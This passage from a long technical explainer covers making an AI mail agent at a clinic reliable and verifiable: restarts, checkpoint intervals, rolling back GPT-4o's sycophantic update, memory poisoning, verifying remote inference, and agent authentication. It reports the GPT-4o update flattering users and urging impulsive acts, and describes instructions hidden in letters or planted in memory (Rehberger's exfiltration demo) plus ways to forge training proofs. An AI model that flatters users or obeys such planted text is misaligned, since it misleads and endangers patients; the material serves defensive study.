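4. The replica compares its data with the other replicas' data through a tree of hashes, and fetches any parts that are out of date or altered.

The replicas take turns restarting, and each one keeps answering requests while it recovers. Most restarted replicas are healthy, and taking a healthy one out of service could leave too few to outvote the faulty ones.

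A group of 3f + 1 replicas that regularly restart and change their keys can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as no more than f occur within one window of time. The window is roughly the time between a replica's restarts plus twice the time between key changes. In tests with four file servers, restarts every 3.5 minutes and new keys every 15 seconds gave a window of 4 minutes and slowed the service by 16%. With more data to check, a window of 10.5 minutes slowed it by 2%. The shortest window, 1.5 minutes, slowed it by 27%. Castro and Liskov simulated the restarts and the special hardware, so these figures are estimates of what a complete system would achieve.

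Suppose an attacker needs an hour to break into each server. With a 4-minute window, the first server is clean again long before the attacker gets into the second. But if the same method works on all four, the attacker can break into them all within seconds. To make that less likely, Castro and Liskov suggest giving the servers different operating systems or different administrators, or generating a new, randomized version of the software at each restart so that the old attack may no longer work. An attacker could also slow down recoveries by flooding the network, so the servers time each recovery and alert an administrator if one takes too long.

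If the clinic serves its model from four machines, scheduled restarts are simple because the weights don't change in use. Each machine reloads the file and checks its hash. That removes an intruder who has altered one machine, but after the restart all four copies will still follow the same instruction hidden in a letter.

### How often to save a training run

During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed file to restart from. Operators save checkpoints and, after a failure, restart from the last one and repeat the work done since. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat but takes more time.

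Let C be the time that training stops for each checkpoint, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M, so repeated work takes up a share T/(2M). The total is

C/T + T/(2M).

It is smallest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

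T = √(2CM).

John Young published this formula in 1974 and John Daly refined it in 2006, so engineers call it the Young–Daly interval. It assumes that failures occur at random and that C is much shorter than M.

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 3.1 hours (about 11,100 seconds). If saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 11,100), or about 820 seconds (just under 14 minutes).

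| Interval | Time spent saving | Time spent repeating work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10.0% | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| 14 minutes | 3.6% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 30 minutes | 1.7% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 16.2% | 17.0% |

Finding the cause of a failure and restarting also take time. This doesn't change the best interval, but at ten minutes per failure it would add another 5%.

At the best interval the total loss is √(2C/M), which grows with the size of the cluster because larger clusters fail more often. Ten times as many chips fail about ten times as often, so the best interval falls to a little over 4 minutes and the loss rises from 7% to 23%. To avoid this, operators have to reduce the time lost to each checkpoint.

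*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that shortens the pause for each checkpoint by avoiding distant storage. Each GPU copies its share of the training state into its own machine's main memory and sends a second copy to another machine when the network is idle. On more than 16,000 GPUs, an ordinary checkpoint of a 256-billion-weight model stopped training for about 13 seconds, while ByteRobust's stopped it for 0.02 seconds. At Llama 3's failure rate, the formula gives a checkpoint interval of 9 minutes for the ordinary method and 21 seconds for ByteRobust. ByteRobust saves even more often, after every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%.

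The system also shortens the restart itself by keeping spare machines that are already checked and loaded with the right software. Wan and colleagues choose the number of spares to be enough in 99% of cases, assuming that machines fail independently. For a cluster of 1,024 machines, that number is four. A broken network switch can disconnect 32 machines at once, and then the system has to fetch and prepare the remaining replacements.

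Like Candea and colleagues' recovery program, ByteRobust often acts before anyone knows the cause of a failure. When a job hangs, it may remove a whole group of eight machines, even though usually only one or two are faulty. Across 19 large training jobs, removing machines that live monitoring had flagged resolved 33% of failures, and retrying resolved 23%. Engineers keep changing the training code during a run that lasts months, and returning to an earlier version resolved another 9%.

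A three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive work. Faults without a clear signal took longer to recover from. Recovery took a minute and a half on average after an ordinary GPU software error, but 71 minutes after a "not a number" value. A detector that catches a hardware error at once, like Altenbernd and colleagues', limits the lost work to a single step.

### Withdrawing a deployed model

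A company can also return a deployed model to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update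 after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

It took about three days to recognize the fault and two more to remove it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had passed its tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model before release and seemed to like it, but this was poor evidence that nothing was wrong, because a flattering model would probably do well in such a trial.

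Some expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its test results were favorable, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considers that decision the biggest mistake in the episode. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and let behavior problems block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

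OpenAI could roll back because it still had the old model and could serve it on the same machines. The clinic needs to store its old weights with the matching chat template, settings and software, since old weights may behave differently with a new template. Its protection against rollback attacks would also block the restore, because it rejects any version older than the last one accepted. The usual solution is to release the old files again under a higher version number, signed through the normal process. Otherwise someone would have to switch off the version check in an emergency, when an attacker would benefit most.

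### When every saved copy has the fault

ByteRobust's frequent checkpoints protect against machine crashes. They help much less with a fault discovered a month later, because newer checkpoints have replaced the ones from before the fault. The clinic has the same problem if it retrains every week and keeps only the last four versions. A false record that entered the data in January and is discovered in June will have affected all four.

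Keeping copies at increasing intervals solves this with little storage. Four weekly and twelve monthly versions, at 16 gigabytes each, take 256 gigabytes and reach back a year. If a test can reveal the fault, the clinic can use it to search for the newest clean version. It tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the newest clean one, and repeats, which takes about four tests for sixteen versions. This search fails if the fault is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because every version will pass the test.

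A model trained from scratch may have no useful clean checkpoint. Developers shuffle the training data, so poisoned documents are spread over the whole run. If 250 of them are in random positions, the first appears on average 1/251 (0.4%) of the way through training. One document is unlikely to do any harm by itself, but a developer who wants weights trained on no poisoned documents has to go back nearly to the beginning.

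Checkpoints for continuing a training run also take more space than finished weights because they include the running averages the training program keeps for each weight. According to Wan and colleagues, these averages take six times as much memory as the weights. For an 8-billion-weight model, that would add 96 gigabytes to the 16 for the weights.

### An agent's memory

A language model in use is close to crash-only software. Its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, and a new conversation starts without the text of the last one. But many agents also have a persistent memory of notes that they write while working and read at the start of later sessions. Candea and colleagues warn that the more data moves out of a program into separate stores, the less a restart cleans up. An agent's stored notes can also change what it does next.

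Suppose an attacker hides text in a letter to the clinic, telling the agent to note that the local pharmacy has a new address. The agent saves the note. The next morning the server restarts, secure boot succeeds, and the weights have the right hash. The agent then reads its notes and sends a patient's prescription to the attacker.

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from an untrusted website could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In his demonstration, the ChatGPT app for Mac then sent the user's later conversations to his server, and starting a new chat didn't stop it. Memory can also strengthen a fault that nobody planted. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

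Erasing the whole memory removes the bad note along with everything useful. Restoring last week's copy works if the agent wrote the bad note after that copy was made. The clinic can make a more precise repair if it has recorded which letter each note came from. It can then delete the notes from the bad letter, but it must also delete any notes the agent wrote in sessions where it had read them. If the agent reads all its notes at the start of every session, the clinic must delete every note written since the first bad one.

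Several habits limit the damage:

- Staff approve any note that changes an address, a dose or a rule before the agent can use it.
- Notes expire after a few weeks unless someone renews them, much as crash-only components only borrow their resources.
- The agent looks up addresses and prescriptions in the clinic's database each time instead of relying on its notes.

### Actions that a restart doesn't undo

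Restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o did not help people who had already followed the replaced version's bad advice. A database can cancel an unfinished transaction when a component restarts, but restarting cannot take back a letter that a patient has already read.

Restarting can add to the harm. Suppose the clinic's server crashes just after the agent answers a letter and before it records the reply. After the restart, the letter is still marked unanswered, so the agent replies again. Candea and colleagues distinguish requests that a program can safely repeat, such as looking up a patient, from those it can't, such as placing an order. For an order, the system needs either a way to cancel it or a compensating action, such as a refund.

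The clinic can give each incoming letter a number and have the mail server refuse a second reply to the same number. Comparing the text of the replies would not work, because the model may word the second one differently. The clinic can also hold replies for an hour before sending them, so that staff can delete them if something goes wrong. An hour would have been far too short for a fault like GPT-4o's, which took days to recognize. The clinic also needs a list of which model version wrote each sent reply, so that it knows which patients to telephone.

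### Choosing the version to go back to

A bootloader is "known-good" if its hash matches that of an approved file. For a model's weights, a matching hash shows only that they are the weights somebody tested. In Candea and colleagues' experiment, the known-good copy of the website could also supply the right answer to any request, but no copy of a language model can supply the right text for every letter to a patient.

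The version OpenAI restored was better than the update, but it had not been verified to behave well either. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

A long record of use is better evidence than a short test. If an old version has answered 40,000 letters without a known harmful reply, its failure rate on similar letters is below about 1 in 13,000 by the rule of three, though some harmful replies may go unnoticed because patients don't always complain. But the clinic may have replaced that version to fix a flaw, so it should record known problems, test results and dates of use with each stored version.

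If no stored version seems safe enough, the clinic can switch the agent off and have its staff answer the mail, much like turning the railway signals red when two programs disagree. This fallback works only if enough staff still know how to do the job and can reach the patient records without the agent.

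## Verifying a computation run by someone else

A clinic that doesn't want its own server can pay a provider to run the model. It sends a letter over the internet and gets a reply, without seeing the weights, the settings or the chip. The provider states which model it used, but a cheaper model's reply might look just as good. The clinic has a similar problem if it hires a company to fine-tune the model. It receives eight billion numbers and has only the company's assurance that they came from the right records and settings.

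A wrong reply may have an innocent cause. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that served the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some services' tool use was only 61 to 72% similar to that of a reference version. Anthropic took weeks to notice a bug in its own service that often blocked the most likely next word, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

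The clinic can repeat some of the work, ask for a cryptographic proof, or insist on special hardware.

| Method | What the clinic has to trust | Extra cost | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it again | The machine that repeats the work | Depends on how much the clinic repeats | Rare cheating, and changes small enough to pass for rounding |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time in a leading 2026 prototype | Anything outside the proved computation, such as a wrong database entry |
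| Trusted hardware | The chip maker and everyone who can touch the machine | Usually a few percent | Physical tampering |

### Why an exact repeat often fails

The simplest check is to send the same request to a trusted copy of the model and compare the replies. But two honest servers can return different replies, because the number of requests a server is handling affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights and no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different replies.

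Mixture-of-experts models can have another source of variation. Each token (word fragment) passes through only a few of the network's many parts, called experts, and there may be a limit on how many tokens from each batch an expert can process. Other customers' requests in the same batch can therefore affect which experts process the clinic's letter.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines published a remedy called batch-invariant computation. A GPU normally splits a long sum into more pieces when it has few requests, to keep all its processors busy. A batch-invariant program always splits the sum the same way, even if that leaves some processors idle. The operations that need this are matrix multiplication, attention and normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model at a steady scale. With the new programs, Thinking Machines got the same reply every time, but one task took 42 seconds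 instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for serving models, adopted the method.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that batch-invariant programs slow down every request, even those nobody needs to reproduce. Their system generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in a fixed order, and rolls back whenever the two results differ.

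Once the computation is repeatable, the clinic can compare hashes. But both machines need the same model, software and type of chip.

### Comparing replies within a tolerance

Many providers use several types of chip and their own software, so Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that allows for rounding differences. It relies on how a server picks each token. The model gives every possible token a score, the server adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. A setting called temperature sets the size of the random numbers.

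The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a program can generate the same sequence again. If the clinic and the provider agree on the seed, they add the same random numbers, and only the scores can differ. Suppose a reply is about to name the day of an appointment, and a trusted copy of the model gives these totals:

| Next word | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
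| Tuesday | 4.00 | 0.70 | 4.70 |
| Wednesday | 3.20 | 1.49 | 4.69 |
| Friday | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |

The trusted copy would pick Tuesday. If the provider's reply has Wednesday, the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but if it has Friday, the gap is 2.40, which suggests a different model or setting. DiFR caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for servers known to be honest. The checker feeds the letter and the reply into the model together and gets the scores for every position in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as writing the reply again.

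On two models with 8 billion weights each, DiFR needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed or the use of 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit ones. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the key-value cache (the model's saved data on earlier tokens) in 8 bits. Even a wrongly configured model often matches the trusted copy on more than 95% of tokens, compared with over 98% for honest servers. DiFR needs many tokens because the matching ones are no evidence of a fault.

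The check worked less well on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. When the honest servers used different types of chip, their results varied so much that the standard score couldn't detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps could detect it.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures only how likely the model was to write the reply. A 4-bit model passed that check after its temperature was adjusted to make its replies as likely, on average, as the original model's. DiFR still detected the 4-bit model, because the seed leaves almost no choice of tokens.

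Another version of DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's activations and can detect 4-bit weights within two tokens. However, a provider could pass this check with any text, even text the model didn't write, by running the right model over it and sending the resulting activations.

Both versions require the model's weights, so customers can use either version only with open-weight models. The version that compares tokens also requires the provider to accept a seed. The clinic can avoid needing a seed by asking for replies without randomness, but a dishonest provider could then use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others.

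### How many spot checks are enough

The clinic doesn't have to repeat everything. The calculation is the same as for its test letters: if a provider cheats on a fraction f of the steps, and the clinic checks n steps at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A "step" here can be a reply, or one update of the weights in training.

| Share of steps that are false | Chance of detection with 100 checks | With 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
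|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | practically 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of steps, so 299 checks work as well for a million replies as for ten thousand. A provider that cheats to save money has to do it often, so a few hundred random checks will usually expose it. But they will almost certainly miss a single false reply, which is all someone needs to harm one particular patient.

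The formula assumes that checking a false step always exposes it. If a check detects a false step only half the time, the clinic has to replace f with f/2. The provider must also commit to its results, for example with a Merkle root, before it learns which steps the clinic will check. Otherwise it could do only those steps honestly.

The clinic should also judge each letter separately when it suspects occasional cheating. If the provider uses 4-bit weights for one letter in a hundred, averaging over all the letters would hide the difference.

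### Checking a training run

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies spot checks to training. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings and a record of the data used in between. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next set and accepts if the result is close enough to what the trainer saved. To save work, the verifier checks the intervals in which the weights moved furthest, on the assumption that someone who faked the training would have to make a large jump somewhere.

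The tolerance was a weakness. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how someone who had only the finished weights could fake a training history for them. The forger makes up a series of saved weights that moves toward the finished ones in small steps, then slightly alters the training examples so that each interval, when repeated, ends within the tolerance. This took less computation than honest training. A year later, a group that included several of the method's inventors published attacks that needed even less computation and worked for a wider range of verification settings. As with rebuilt quantized files, forgery is much harder when the check requires identical bits.

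*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that exactly repeats a random 1% of training updates without storing the full weights at every update. At each update, the system computes a short summary of the weights, hashes the summary and the data, and adds the hashes to a signed chain. If the trainer secretly alters the weights between two updates, the summary will change unless the alteration affects many weights in a very particular way. Training a model with 2 billion weights under this system took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

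Their tests spread the undeclared training data evenly over the run. By the formula above, checking 1% of updates gives a 92% chance of catching at least one false update if there are 250, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. A trainer who put all the harmful examples into one update would probably escape detection, although concentrating them might make the poisoning less effective.

The larger weakness is that the program that makes the signed records runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program because its code is scrambled. Cryptographers broke the first published scrambling scheme of this kind within about two years, so this assumption is much less safe than assuming that a hash or a signature is secure.

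### Settling a dispute between two providers

In refereed delegation, the clinic gives the same job to two providers and needs only one of them to be honest. *Verde* (2025) adapts the idea to machine learning. For a training run of a million steps, it could work like this:

1. Both providers train the model and keep a hash of the training state after every step.
2. If their final hashes match, the clinic accepts the result. If not, a referee asks both for the hash from the halfway point.
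3. If the halfway hashes match, the dispute must lie in the second half. Otherwise the providers had already diverged in the first half. The referee halves the range again and again, and after 20 rounds it has found a step that both providers started from the same state and finished in different ones.
4. A step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The referee searches among them for one where the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output.
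5. The referee carries out this one operation and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The referee never has to train anything, so an ordinary computer may be enough. But honest providers must produce identical bits, so *Verde* includes a library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations.

The clinic pays for the whole computation twice, and it won't detect the cheating if both providers cheat in the same way. *Verde* warns that providers might collude, or might share a fault because they rent machines from the same data center. But if the clinic hires ten providers, only one has to be honest, whereas a majority vote would need at least six.

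### Turning a network into equations

With a cryptographic proof, the clinic can check a reply without repeating the computation or having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that running the model on the clinic's letter with the committed weights produces that reply. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the clinic learns nothing else about the weights.

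To make such a proof, the provider rewrites the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. The arithmetic is modular, which means that only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number counts. Real systems use very large primes, but 101 will do for an example. Suppose one small unit of a network has the weights 3 and −2, receives the inputs 4 and 5, adds up the products, and replaces any negative total with zero. The provider has to satisfy these conditions:

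- 3 × 4 = 12
- −2 × 5 = −10, which is the same as 91 when only remainders count
- 12 + 91 = 103, which leaves the remainder 2
- the pair (2, 2) appears in a table that lists every allowed total and the output that belongs to it

The table is there because rules such as "replace negative numbers with zero" are awkward to express using only additions and multiplications. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that provers use tables for most network functions other than plain sums and products.

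A network mostly computes long sums, and the sumcheck protocol, a method from around 1990, lets the clinic verify a sum without adding it up. Suppose g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy, and the provider claims that g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 17.

1. The provider adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the resulting formula, 5 + 7x. The clinic works out its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 17.
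2. The clinic picks a random number for x, say 4, where the formula gives 33. The provider now has to show that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 33, which has half as many terms. It sends g(4,y) = 14 + 5y. The values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 19, and they add up to 33.
3. The clinic picks a random y, say 6, where this formula gives 44. It computes g(4,6) and gets 44 too.

If the true total is 17 and the provider claims 18, it has to send a false formula in step 1. Two different formulas of this kind graph as straight lines that cross at most once, so the false formula will almost certainly give a wrong value at the clinic's random x. The provider then has to defend another false total in the next round. In the end it has to claim a false value of g, which the clinic can check directly.

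A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In a real proof, g depends on the secret weights, so the provider supplies the final value of g along with evidence that it matches the commitment. A hash of all earlier messages also replaces each of the clinic's random choices, so the provider can produce the whole proof alone. Arithmetic with remainders is exact, so none of these checks has to allow for rounding error, unlike Freivalds' check on an ordinary chip.

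### How long a proof takes

Proofs are slow because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while a proof may need numbers of up to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. In one system that Xia and colleagues review, proving a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model used a total of 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory. The work fit on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the system handled one layer at a time.

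In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues still thought zero-knowledge proofs took too much computation to use with language models. A year later, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). On a single H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove the same number for the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

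Other recent systems include *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *Sable* (2026). The table converts the published figures for these systems and the older zkLLM into tokens per second.

| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 124 million | 2.9 | Processor without a GPU |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 1.4 | Processor without a GPU |
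| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | 32 billion | about 40 to 65 | One GPU, newer than the A100 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 17 billion | 110 | One H100 GPU |

The systems prove different things. Sable reproduces every rounding step but doesn't yet hide the weights, while zkLLM hides the weights but approximates some functions. The Attestable figure comes from a company that sells proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company hasn't named its proof system, so outsiders can't examine its security claims.

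With FlashProve, the provider first spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights, which covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on a 24-thread processor. If a service answers 200 letters a day, one H100 could prove that day's replies in about half an hour. This would be much harder for a large provider, because proofs take about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the same text through the model.

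FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens, which letters and patient files can easily exceed. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers and no randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. To get exact proofs, a provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version, and any safety tests would have to cover that version.

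The clinic also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve comes with a slow checker that its developers mathematically proved correct, and a fast one for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved the fast one correct. Help Net Security notes that someone still has to confirm by hand that the mathematical statements describe the right protocol.

Proofs of training take longer to produce. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues cite two to four minutes to prove each fine-tuning step, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would take about one and a half to three days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that such a proof can rule out swapped examples, skipped updates and changed settings. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen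 and Wang, 2026) argues that proofs could eventually cover the largest training runs, for which regulators now rely on developers' own reports.

Spot checks can also reduce this overhead, because the provider commits to all its results and then proves only those that the clinic picks at random. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this kind of random sampling for checks between parties that distrust each other. Its main plan is to rerun the sampled computations on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature.

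Agents are harder to verify because they consult outside sources. A proof can cover the arithmetic that turned a database's answer, "5 mg", into a sentence, but the provider could have made up that answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no general zero-knowledge method exists for computations that consult outside sources, even if both sides have plenty of time. The problem becomes solvable if the source signs each answer, so the clinic's database should sign its replies to the agent.

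### A signed report from the chip

Trusted hardware replaces the proof with a signature from the chip. The provider runs the model in an enclave, an isolated part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the owner's operating system can't read it. Remote attestation is the procedure by which the clinic checks an enclave from a distance. 0G (2026), a company that sells the service, uses Intel processors with NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs. In general, such a system works as follows:

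1. The manufacturer gives every chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, much as in measured boot.
3. The GPU switches to its own protected mode and signs a report on its firmware. Software in the enclave checks the report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
4. The enclave creates a new key pair, and the private key never leaves it.
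5. The clinic sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the hash of the software and the enclave's new public key. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
6. The clinic checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the firmware version, and compares the hash with the one it expects.
7. The clinic encrypts its letters so that only the enclave can read them, and the enclave signs each reply.

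The clinic needs to know which hash to expect in step 6. If the provider publishes the source code of its serving program and the build is reproducible, anyone can compute the hash. As with measured boot, the report covers the model only if the program also hashes the weights as it loads them.

Attestation adds far less overhead than a proof. In 2024, Phala, another company that sells such services, measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical language-model requests on an H100, mainly from encrypting data moving between the processor and the GPU. The slowdown was almost zero for larger models. noze reports that Google uses attestation in its Private AI Compute service, where a machine receives its credentials only after passing the check.

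### When the attacker owns the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with access to the server puts a small device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than about $1,000. These processors encrypt memory, but to save time and space they always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an attacker watching the traffic can recognize repeated values. From these patterns, WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secret keys used to vouch for enclaves. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. TEE.fail also affected GPUs, because their protection relies partly on the processor's report.

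Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand attacks by people with physical access. noze notes that NVIDIA's description of the H100's protection also excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". This exclusion matters here because the clinic wants to check the party that owns the machine. In March 2026, months after the attacks, 0G still advertised that its system made unauthorized access to data "physically impossible".

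Attestation still protects the clinic against intruders who break in over the network and against employees who can't enter the machine room. A large cloud company also has more to lose from a discovered forgery than an unknown operator does, so the clinic should find out who runs the machines and where they are. The clinic could also combine methods. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes using enclaves for quick replies and checking a random sample of them with zero-knowledge proofs. It reports 99% of normal speed, but only in simulations.

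### Verified replies that are still wrong

If the clinic's model learned a wrong maximum dose during training, a rerun will produce the same wrong letter, a zero-knowledge proof of the computation will be valid, and an enclave will sign the letter. The same is true of a backdoored model. If the training data was poisoned, a proof of training shows only that the trainer followed the declared steps on that data.

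The provider may also add text that the clinic never sees, such as an instruction to recommend a particular pharmacy. If the proof or report covers the complete input, the clinic can detect the addition by comparing that input with what it sent. The check will pass despite the addition if the proof or report shows only that the model ran on some input, without specifying which.

Verification makes earlier tests more useful. *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out proofs of which model version is running as feasible and commercially useful, because auditors could then tell whether their earlier test results still apply. For the clinic, a valid proof would show that a patient's letter came from the exact weights that passed the clinic's tests.

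## Authenticating agents and their instructions

Even when the clinic knows which weights produced a reply, its database server still has to decide whether to give the agent a patient's file. Authentication establishes who is making the request, authorization determines what they may do, and delegation establishes on whose behalf they are acting. A server can handle one of these correctly and another badly. For example, if it recognizes the agent but lets it read every file, a nurse who may see only her own patients' files can read the rest by asking the agent.

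### One request from login to reply

Suppose a nurse called Ana asks the agent to answer a letter from patient 4711.

1. The agent's program sends Ana to the clinic's login service, together with the hash of a random number it has just generated.
2. Ana logs in there, so the agent never sees her password, and agrees that the agent may read this patient's file.
3. The login service gives the program a one-time code. To exchange the code for a token, the program has to reveal the random number, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.
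4. The agent sends the token to the database server along with its query.
5. The server checks the login service's signature on the token and the expiry time. It also checks that the token is meant for this server and covers this query. Then it returns the file.
6. The agent writes the reply and sends it through the mail server, which requires a separate token.

The token for the database is a short signed record:

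```
issuer:    the clinic's login service
user:      Ana
agent:     mail agent
audience:  patient database
scope:     read file 4711
expires:   in 10 minutes
```

Many online services use a standard called OAuth for such requests. Its permissions, called scopes, are often broader than this one. *MCP Security II*, a course page on connecting agents to tools, gives "notes:read" and "notes:delete" as typical scopes. A scope like "notes:read" would cover every patient's notes, so the database server would need its own rule about which files Ana may see.

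The audience line stops a fake server from reusing an agent's token at the real one. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* describes a customer who searches the web for a tool server and lands on one that only looks legitimate. Whoever runs the fake server could take the token the agent sends and try it at the real server, but the real server would reject it because the audience line shows it was meant for a different server.

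### What a thief can do with a token

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A key-bound token contains the hash of a public key, and the agent has to sign each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the server's address, the time and a unique number, so an eavesdropper can't reuse it for another request.

| What the attacker has | With a bearer token | With a key-bound token |
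|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token, for example from a log file | Can do everything the token allows until it expires | Can do nothing |
| Control of the agent's machine, with the private key locked in a chip | Can copy the token and use it elsewhere until it expires | Can use it only through that machine |
| A letter that gets the agent to misuse the token | Can do whatever the agent can be talked into | The same |

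Short token lifetimes and narrow scopes limit the damage in every row. Binding the token to a key does not help in the last row, because nothing has been stolen and the agent itself signs the harmful request with its own key.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this problem its name. Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory, SYSX, because it kept a statistics file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user presumably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

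The compiler had two authorities, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy explains why the obvious fixes don't work. The compiler can't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users sometimes have good reasons to ask for that. It can't keep a list of sensitive files either, because the list would have to change whenever someone adds a file. Tymshare then let programs specify whose authority they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

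Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct output there just by naming it. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* shows how to do this on a present-day system. A small launcher program opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler, which then doesn't need general permission to write files.

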